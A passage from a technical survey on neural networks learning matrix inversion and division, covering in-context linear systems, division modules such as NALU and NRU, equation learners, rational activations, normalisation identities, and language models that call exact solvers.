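Since yᵢ = A⁻¹xᵢ, the average of yᵢxᵢᵀ equals A⁻¹ times the average of xᵢxᵢᵀ. The xᵢ are Gaussian vectors with mean zero and covariance Σ, so for a long prompt the average of xᵢxᵢᵀ is close to Σ. The prediction is then close to PA⁻¹ΣQx, which equals the correct answer, A⁻¹x, if P = I and Q = Σ⁻¹.

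So the model gets A⁻¹ directly from the prompt, and the only inverse it has to learn is Σ⁻¹, a fixed matrix that it can store in its weights. *A theory of diversity for random matrices* (Cole, Lu and Sehgal, 2026), a follow-up paper, uses the same model but writes the task as y = Ax, with no inverse.

The theory assumes that ‖A‖ and ‖A⁻¹‖ stay below fixed limits for all matrices in training and testing. This excludes matrices close to singular, and therefore any distribution that, like the Gaussian, can produce them. The error bounds get worse as the limit on ‖A⁻¹‖ increases. But a nearly singular A is a smaller obstacle here than in ordinary inversion, because the yᵢ in the prompt grow along with A⁻¹.

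The main question is whether a model trained on some matrices A works for others. *In-Context Learning of Linear Systems* calls a training distribution *diverse* relative to a test distribution if every pair (P, Q) that is optimal for the first, in the limit of long prompts, is also optimal for the second. A pair is optimal when PA⁻¹ΣQ = A⁻¹ for every training matrix A. Writing N for ΣQ, we can rearrange this to P⁻¹ = A⁻¹NA. The right-hand side must be the same for any two training matrices A₁ and A₂, which means that N commutes with A₁A₂⁻¹. (The published proof says this of P, for which the factors should be in the other order, but the theorem is unaffected.)

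If only multiples of the identity commute with all these products, then N = cI and P = I/c for some number c. The prediction is then guaranteed to be correct for every matrix A, including matrices that do not resemble the training matrices and those on the other side of the singular set.

A distribution of diagonal matrices fails the condition because diagonal matrices commute. With Σ = I, P = (1 0; 0 2) and Q = P⁻¹, the model applies PA⁻¹P⁻¹, which equals A⁻¹ for any diagonal A, so the training error is zero. But for A = (2 2; 2 3), whose inverse is (1.5 −1; −1 1), the model applies (1.5 −0.5; −2 1). The same problem arises whenever all training matrices share one set of perpendicular eigenvectors.

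The paper describes diversity as necessary and sufficient for transfer. It is necessary for guaranteeing that every optimal pair transfers, but without diverse training data, a particular training run may still end at a pair that does. In one experiment, all training matrices were multiples of the 10×10 identity. A model that started near P = Q = I transferred to other matrices, while one that started near a different optimal pair did noticeably worse. As with the functions that fit 1/x on an interval, more than one solution fit the training data, and the starting weights determined which one the model learned.

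Diversity is usually easy to achieve. Cole and colleagues consider training matrices of the form K + V, where K is fixed and symmetric with distinct eigenvalues, and V is random. Anything that commutes with K is diagonal in the basis of its eigenvectors. A non-zero entry of V that links two neighbouring eigenvectors forces the corresponding diagonal values to be equal, and a full chain of such links leaves only multiples of the identity. If each link is missing from a given sample with probability c, then K together with N independent samples is diverse with probability at least

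1 − (d − 1)cᴺ

for d×d matrices. For d = 32 and c = ½, twenty samples fail with probability below 0.003%.

Tests of the trained models agree with the theory. A model trained on 10×10 matrices with random eigenvectors and eigenvalues between 1 and 2 was almost as accurate on matrices with other ranges of eigenvalues as on its training distribution. It also transferred between differential equations with differently distributed coefficients. Charton's models, by contrast, mostly failed when the eigenvalues changed sign, but they had to compute the inverse from A.

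Changing the distribution of the xᵢ does cause a failure. If their covariance is Σ′ at test time, the prediction for a long prompt is A⁻¹Σ′Σ⁻¹x. Doubling all the vectors in the prompt multiplies the covariance by four, so the prediction is four times too large. More examples do not help, because the error comes from the stored Σ⁻¹. The experiments confirmed this failure when the entries of the vectors became correlated.

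With d independent examples, one could avoid the problem by calculating A⁻¹ exactly, but this would require inverting the matrix whose columns are the xᵢ. Lutz and colleagues study this task, with the xᵢ as the columns of A and the yᵢ as the columns of B. Their deeper network works on this inversion layer by layer, while the one-layer model replaces it with a constant. In both cases, the trained weights store something that a general method would compute from the input.

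### Networks that solve each matrix from scratch

Some methods for "neural" matrix inversion, which go back to 1987, involve no training examples at all. They take one matrix A and treat the entries of the unknown inverse X as the quantities to adjust. The network then minimises the sum of the squared entries of AX − I. With gradient descent, each step is

X ← X − hAᵀ(AX − I),

where h is the step size. Multiplying out shows that I − AX becomes (I − hAAᵀ)(I − AX). For an invertible A, the error therefore shrinks to zero from any starting point, as long as h is positive and less than 2/σ_max².

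This is much slower than Newton–Schulz iteration. With h = 1/σ_max², reducing the error to 1% of its starting value can take 459 steps when κ = 10 and about 4.6 million when κ = 1000. A nearly singular matrix slows the method, but the network can still reach the right answer if it keeps running.

A network of this kind runs a new minimisation for every matrix, whereas a trained network needs only one pass through its layers. It has no training region, so the question of extrapolation does not arise. Even if it inverts matrices of every kind, that is not evidence that a network trained on examples can do the same.

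## Networks with division or symmetry built in

The exact formula for the inverse, adj(M)/det(M), divides by a number that can be arbitrarily close to zero, and no common network contains such a division. A designer can add one and train the network to learn the rest of the formula. A designer can also keep an ordinary network and use identities that the inverse satisfies, so that the network has less to learn.

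### Division as a weight of −1

To multiply two numbers we can add their logarithms, and to divide them we can subtract. Trask, Hill and colleagues (2018), in *Neural Arithmetic Logic Units*, built this into a small network module, the NALU. One part of it computes

exp(w₁ log(|x₁| + ε) + w₂ log(|x₂| + ε) + …),

where the constant ε keeps the logarithm finite at zero. A weight of 1 multiplies by the input, a weight of −1 divides by it, and a weight of 0 ignores it. The formula for the weights favours these three values. A second part of the module adds and subtracts, and a trained gate chooses between the two.

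With one input and a weight of −1, the result is 1/(|x| + ε), which has the wrong sign for negative x and equals 1/ε at zero instead of growing without limit. The module is therefore locally bounded, and the theorems of Ji and colleagues still apply. For positive x away from zero, though, it follows 1/x however large x gets, which no ReLU network can do.

Trask and colleagues scored division outside the training range on a scale where 0 is perfect and 100 is the error of an untrained network. The NALU scored 0.7 and the best ordinary network 37.2. When the inputs arrived one after another instead of all at once, the NALU scored above 999. Trask and colleagues blame small denominators, which turn a slight drift into a large error.

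They also trained ordinary networks to return their input unchanged, on numbers between −5 and 5. Many of these networks can represent that function exactly, but their errors rose steeply outside the training range.

### Tests of division modules

In *Learning Division with Neural Arithmetic Logic Modules*, Mistry, Farrahi and Hare (2021) tested whether training reliably finds the right weights. They compared an improved version of the existing Real NPU with two modules of their own, the NRU and the NMRU. All three restore the sign that the NALU loses. The NRU contains 1/x exactly, with no ε. The NMRU also receives the reciprocal of every input, computed with a small ε, so it only has to select the right one.

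Each module had to divide one number by another. In a harder version, it also received eight irrelevant numbers. Every test range was farther from zero than the training range, for example 2 to 6 after training on 1 to 2. A run succeeded if its mean squared error on the test range was below 10⁻⁵. The table gives success rates over 25 random seeds for training ranges that include zero.

| Inputs | Training range | Test range | Real NPU | NRU | NMRU |
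|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −2 to 2 | size 2 to 6 | 64% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | −50 to 50 | size 50 to 100 | 76% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | −100 to 100 | size 100 to 200 | 72% | 100% | 100% |
| 10 | −2 to 2 | size 2 to 6 | 0% | 0% | some successes |
| 10 | −50 to 50 | size 50 to 100 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 10 | −100 to 100 | size 100 to 200 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

With two inputs, the Real NPU succeeded in every run on the eight narrower ranges that did not include zero. To find out why the range from −2 to 2 was harder, Mistry and colleagues gave the two inputs opposite signs and kept both at least 1 away from zero. The module still performed poorly, so mixed signs seem to cause difficulty even when neither input is near zero.

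The NRU is the clearest example of a network that can represent the right function but fail to learn it. It always succeeded with two inputs, but with ten it failed in every run on every range of negative numbers. Mistry and colleagues attribute these failures to its gradients, which become very large or vanish for some combinations of input and weight. The NMRU, which has less to learn, succeeded in 91.6% of ten-input runs across the nine narrower ranges.

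These tests measure extrapolation away from the singular point. Near zero, even a module with perfect weights can fail because of ε. If ε is 10⁻⁷, the module returns 999.9 instead of 1000 at x = 0.001. The relative error is 0.01%, but the squared error is 0.01, a thousand times the threshold for success.

Inverting a 2×2 matrix would be harder still, since a network has to compute ad and bc, subtract bc from ad, and divide by the result. Mistry and colleagues trained only single modules, but they plotted the loss for an addition module followed by each division module. For the Real NPU and the NRU, the loss became very large where the sum was close to zero. In matrix inversion, the divisor ad − bc is close to zero near the singular set.

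### Networks that search for a formula

An equation learner is a network whose units are the operations found in formulas, such as multiplication and sine. Training pushes most of the weights to zero, so that a short formula remains. *Learning Equations for Extrapolation and Control* (Sahoo, Lampert and Martius, 2018) adds division to the last layer. The division unit returns a/b if b is above a threshold θ, and zero otherwise. The threshold shrinks during training and is 10⁻⁴ in tests. Training penalizes denominators below θ, and at intervals it also applies this penalty to unlabelled inputs from the region where the network will be tested.

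Sahoo and colleagues trained the network on sin(πx₁)/(x₂² + 1), with both inputs between −1 and 1, and tested it with inputs between −2 and 2. It found the right formula in all ten runs. But this denominator is never below 1, so the task avoids the difficulty of dividing by numbers near zero. They also trained the network on four formulas without division, and about half the runs succeeded on the hardest one. When the search ends with an approximation instead of the true formula, the network may extrapolate poorly. Martius and Lampert (2016) had already reported this for the version of the network without division, in *Extrapolation and learning equations*.

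For randomly generated formulas, choosing among the trained networks by their simplicity and their accuracy inside the training region usually failed to identify the right one. About 40 labelled examples from outside the region were enough to identify it among more than a hundred candidates, as we would expect if data from inside the region do not fully determine the function.

This network could represent the inverse of a 2×2 matrix, adj(M)/det(M), but only for one sign of the determinant. If it learned the formula from matrices with positive determinant, it would return the zero matrix for every matrix with negative determinant.

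### Why gradient descent has trouble with division

A pole is a point where a denominator reaches zero and the function grows without limit. Garmaev, Gauché and Fink (2026), in *Complex Equation Learner*, use a problem with one parameter to show why division is hard to learn by gradient descent. The model is 1/(x + a), the data come from 1/x, and the right answer is a = 0. Apart from a common factor, each example x contributes

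a / (x(x + a)³)

to the gradient of the squared error. Suppose that a = 1, which puts the model's pole at −1. Examples at −2, −1.5, 0.5 and 1 contribute 0.5, 5.3, 0.6 and 0.1, and all of them push a down towards 0. An example at −0.5 contributes −16 and outweighs the rest, so a moves up, away from the answer. Every example between the model's pole and the true one pushes in the wrong direction. Garmaev and colleagues blame these changes of sign, which make the contributions cancel, and not the poles themselves. They point out that fitting sin(bx) to a sine, which has no poles, causes similar cancellation.

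If all the examples lie between 1 and 2, the outcome depends on the starting value of a. From any a above −1, every example's contribution to the gradient has the same sign as a, so gradient descent with small steps takes a to 0. The model is then correct at 0.1, at 200 and at −1, where every continuation of an ordinary network failed. But if a starts at −3, the model's pole is at 3, and to reach 0 the pole would have to pass through the training data, where the loss rises without limit. Gradient descent moves a towards minus infinity instead.

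Garmaev and colleagues let the weights be complex numbers and use the real part of the output. A pole can then move around the data through the complex plane, much as a path of complex matrices can go around the singular set. They compared the method with the older kind of division network on four rational functions with poles inside the training region. For each function, they used 128 training points with every input between −2 and 2. The test points outside this region had inputs with absolute values between 2 and 4.

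| Network | Mean squared error inside | Mean squared error outside |
|---|---|---|
| Real weights | 130 to 1,300 | 7.9 to 71,000 |
| Complex weights | below 3 × 10⁻⁶ | below 10⁻⁶ |

Garmaev and colleagues conclude that the main difficulty is optimization rather than representational capacity. The comparison probably overstates what the complex weights contribute, since the older network also had an error of 130 outside the training region on an ordinary quadratic. PySR, which searches for formulas with an evolutionary algorithm, also did well on three of the four rational functions. None of these functions has more than two inputs, while the inverse of even a 2×2 matrix has four, so nobody has yet shown that complex weights are enough to learn it.

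### Rational activation functions

A network can also divide inside its activation function. In *Rational Neural Networks have Expressivity Advantages*, Tang and Townsend (2026) use activations of the form P(x)/Q(x), where P and Q are polynomials with trained coefficients. They prove that, on a bounded region, these networks can approximate networks with common smooth activations to within an error of ε, with a size that grows only like a power of log log(1/ε). Conversely, networks with those smooth activations and bounded weights must grow at least like log(1/ε) to approximate some rational functions with poles close to the region.

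These theorems do not cover poles inside the region, and in practice the designers prevent such poles. Tang and Townsend found that real poles can appear during training and make the gradients explode, so they force the denominator to be positive in their experiments. *Balancing Expressivity and Robustness* (2025) does the same for reinforcement learning, with the denominator |b₂x²| + |b₁x| + 1, which is never below 1. Both restrictions make the units locally bounded, which rules out 1/x.

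Even so, the restricted units can do something that ReLU units cannot. With suitable coefficients, one of them computes

10,000x / (10,000x² + 1),

which is within 1% of 1/x for every x at least 0.1 in size, positive or negative, however large. This design therefore contains a function that is accurate far from the singular point on both sides. Training on examples between 1 and 2 need not find it, because many other coefficients fit equally well there. *Neural network-based singularity detection and applications*, a paper from 2025, avoids the search altogether. Its networks have rational activations whose coefficients come from a numerical algorithm, which requires the degrees of the two polynomials in advance.

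### Using what we know about the inverse

The identity (cM)⁻¹ = M⁻¹/c lets us remove the problem of scale without changing the network. Divide M by its norm, let a network G invert the result, and divide the answer by the norm again:

F(M) = G(M/‖M‖) / ‖M‖.

The matrix M = (200 200; 200 300) is a hundred times (2 2; 2 3) and far outside the range where the linear rule works. With normalisation, we first divide M by its spectral norm, 456, which gives (0.438 0.438; 0.438 0.658). If G returns the correct inverse of this matrix, (6.84 −4.56; −4.56 4.56), dividing that by 456 gives (0.015 −0.01; −0.01 0.01), the inverse of M. The network receives only matrices of norm 1, in training and afterwards.

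Changing the last entry to 201 gives the matrix (200 200; 200 201), which is 0.5 away from the singular set. Its inverse, (1.005 −1; −1 1), has entries no larger than about 1. But its norm is 400.5, so dividing by the norm leaves it only 0.0012 away from the singular set, and G has to return entries of about 400. In general, the distance after normalisation is 1/κ, so a badly conditioned matrix becomes nearly singular however far from the singular set it was. Conversely, 0.001·I is only 0.001 away from the singular set, but normalisation turns it into I, which is easy to invert.

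With normalisation, G only has to be accurate on matrices of norm 1. Those with condition number at most K form a closed and bounded set that contains no singular matrix, so by the universal approximation theorem some network G is accurate throughout the set. F then has an equally small relative error on every matrix with condition number at most K, at any scale. But G still has to learn from examples in all directions. If it is trained in a small box around (2 2; 2 3), normalisation extends its accuracy only to multiples of the matrices in that box, which do not include (2 2; 2 6).

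Another identity is that swapping the two rows of M swaps the columns of its inverse and changes the sign of its determinant. For instance, (2 2; 2 1.9) has determinant −0.2. Swapping its rows gives (2 1.9; 2 2), which has determinant 0.2 and inverse (10 −9.5; −10 10). Swapping the columns of that inverse gives (−9.5 10; 10 −10), the inverse of the original matrix. A network that has learned to invert only matrices with positive determinants can therefore also handle those with negative determinants, on the other side of the singular set, provided that something else computes the sign.

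Building in rotations on both sides of M would also reduce the problem to inverting its singular values, which lie between 1/κ and 1 after normalisation. A conventional algorithm would then do nearly all of the inversion, and the network would only have to learn 1/x on that interval. Rocha and colleagues make the same point about networks with built-in symmetries in general. Such a network is exact along the directions that the symmetry covers and extrapolates like any other network along the rest.

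### "Exactness at inference"

Rocha and colleagues turn this into a general claim. They argue that a system generalises to an input outside its training distribution only if its computation there is *structurally equivalent* to the process that generated the data. This means that the computation's parts and operations correspond to those of the process and preserve the relations between them for every admissible input. The system and the process then agree because of this shared structure, rather than because training made them agree in one region. The claim concerns the finished system, so gradient descent can still be used to find the structure. The claim also allows for ordinary rounding errors.

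They mainly argue that whether a network fails to extrapolate depends on the function class. ReLU networks can extrapolate |x| but not x², and if the cause were too little data or too small a network, the networks should fail at both. They also cite a system that learns logical rules through a continuous approximation and then keeps only the rules. After training on the integers from 0 to 6, the resulting program worked for integers of any size.

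For systems with several parts, their rule is that an output has the limits of every trained component it depends on, and no others. The normalised network F is an example. Multiplying M by 7 divides the output by exactly 7, however badly G is trained, because this scaling comes from the norm calculation. The accuracy for a given direction depends on G, so it has all of G's limits. The rule is useful because we can work this out from the design before running any test.

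Rocha and colleagues' general claim, that a wrong structure is wrong everywhere in the same way, is less convincing. Suppose training leaves the one-parameter model at a = 0.001 instead of 0. The resulting function, 1/(x + 0.001), is not equivalent to 1/x, but its relative error depends on x. For positive x the error is 0.001/(x + 0.001), which is about 0.1% at x = 1 and 0.0005% at x = 200, so the model becomes more accurate as x increases away from the training data. At x = 0.001 the error is 50%.

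Newton–Schulz iteration is a problem for the rule about components. Suppose a trained network supplies the starting estimate of 1/a, and three exact steps of the iteration follow. If the network has learned the tangent 1 − a/4, its estimate at a = 3 is wrong by 25%. The three steps reduce the error to 6.25%, 0.39% and 0.0015%. The output is therefore much more accurate than the trained component it depends on, but that component still limits the range, since at a = 5 its estimate is too poor and the iteration diverges. For matrices, a program could detect the divergence from the residual and restart from Aᵀ/‖A‖², which would remove that limit too.

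Rocha and colleagues also give a bound for chains of components, in which each error is multiplied by the Lipschitz constants of all later stages. The bound is compatible with this example because a Newton–Schulz step has a Lipschitz constant close to zero near the right answer. Their remark that later stages transform an error rather than remove it is therefore too pessimistic for self-correcting methods.

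An exact method also doesn't always give a more accurate answer on a real computer. In *MatRL* (2025), an automatically designed variant of Newton–Schulz iteration inverted one type of random matrix more accurately than the standard library routine, but much more slowly. Sobczyk and colleagues found that using a numerically unstable routine for the small inverses inside a language model can reduce the model's test accuracy to zero.

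If "generalises" means having no error at any input, the claim is true almost by definition. Rocha and colleagues seem to mean something close to this, since the only counterexample they would accept is a continuous system that agrees exactly under a shift chosen to make it fail. If "generalises" means being accurate enough to use, an approximation that behaves correctly over a wide range is enough.

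### Calling an exact routine

A language model that can carry out elimination in writing or run a program does not have to learn inversion. The closest published tests of written steps concern determinants. Agarwal, Rajbhar and Tariq J. (2026), in *LinAlg-Bench*, gave ten models whole-number matrices and disabled their tools. Nearly all the answers were right for 3×3 matrices, but for 5×5 matrices four models scored at least 74% and another four at most 12%. Telling five of the weaker models to use elimination did not help much, because they began to make mistakes as soon as fractions appeared, usually in the third or fourth step.

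Those scores are out of date because newer models have replaced the ones tested. In *LLM Mental Math*, an informal check from June 2026, three of the newer models correctly answered all 35 multiplication problems, with numbers of up to nine digits each.

When a program does the calculation, arithmetic is no longer the main difficulty. *Improved Accuracy Scaling with Problem Complexity in LLM Arithmetic Reasoning* (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to solve word problems either in written steps or by writing Python. As the number of operations rose from two to six, accuracy with written steps fell from 69% to 11%, while accuracy with Python stayed at 86% or higher. All 500 Python programs ran without failing, so the remaining wrong answers came from programs that calculated the wrong thing. *Can Large Language Models Solve Engineering Equations?* (2026) similarly found that passing the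 equations to a solver cut the models' errors by 68% to 82% but still left a mean relative error of at least 14%.

For a matrix, calling the routine correctly mostly means copying the entries correctly, and if the matrix is badly conditioned, a small copying error can cause a large error in the inverse. If a model types 2.02 instead of 2.01 in (2 2; 2 2.01), the routine will return 50 instead of 100 for the lower-right entry of the inverse. Multiplying the result by the matrix that the model typed would not reveal the mistake, so the check has to use the original matrix.
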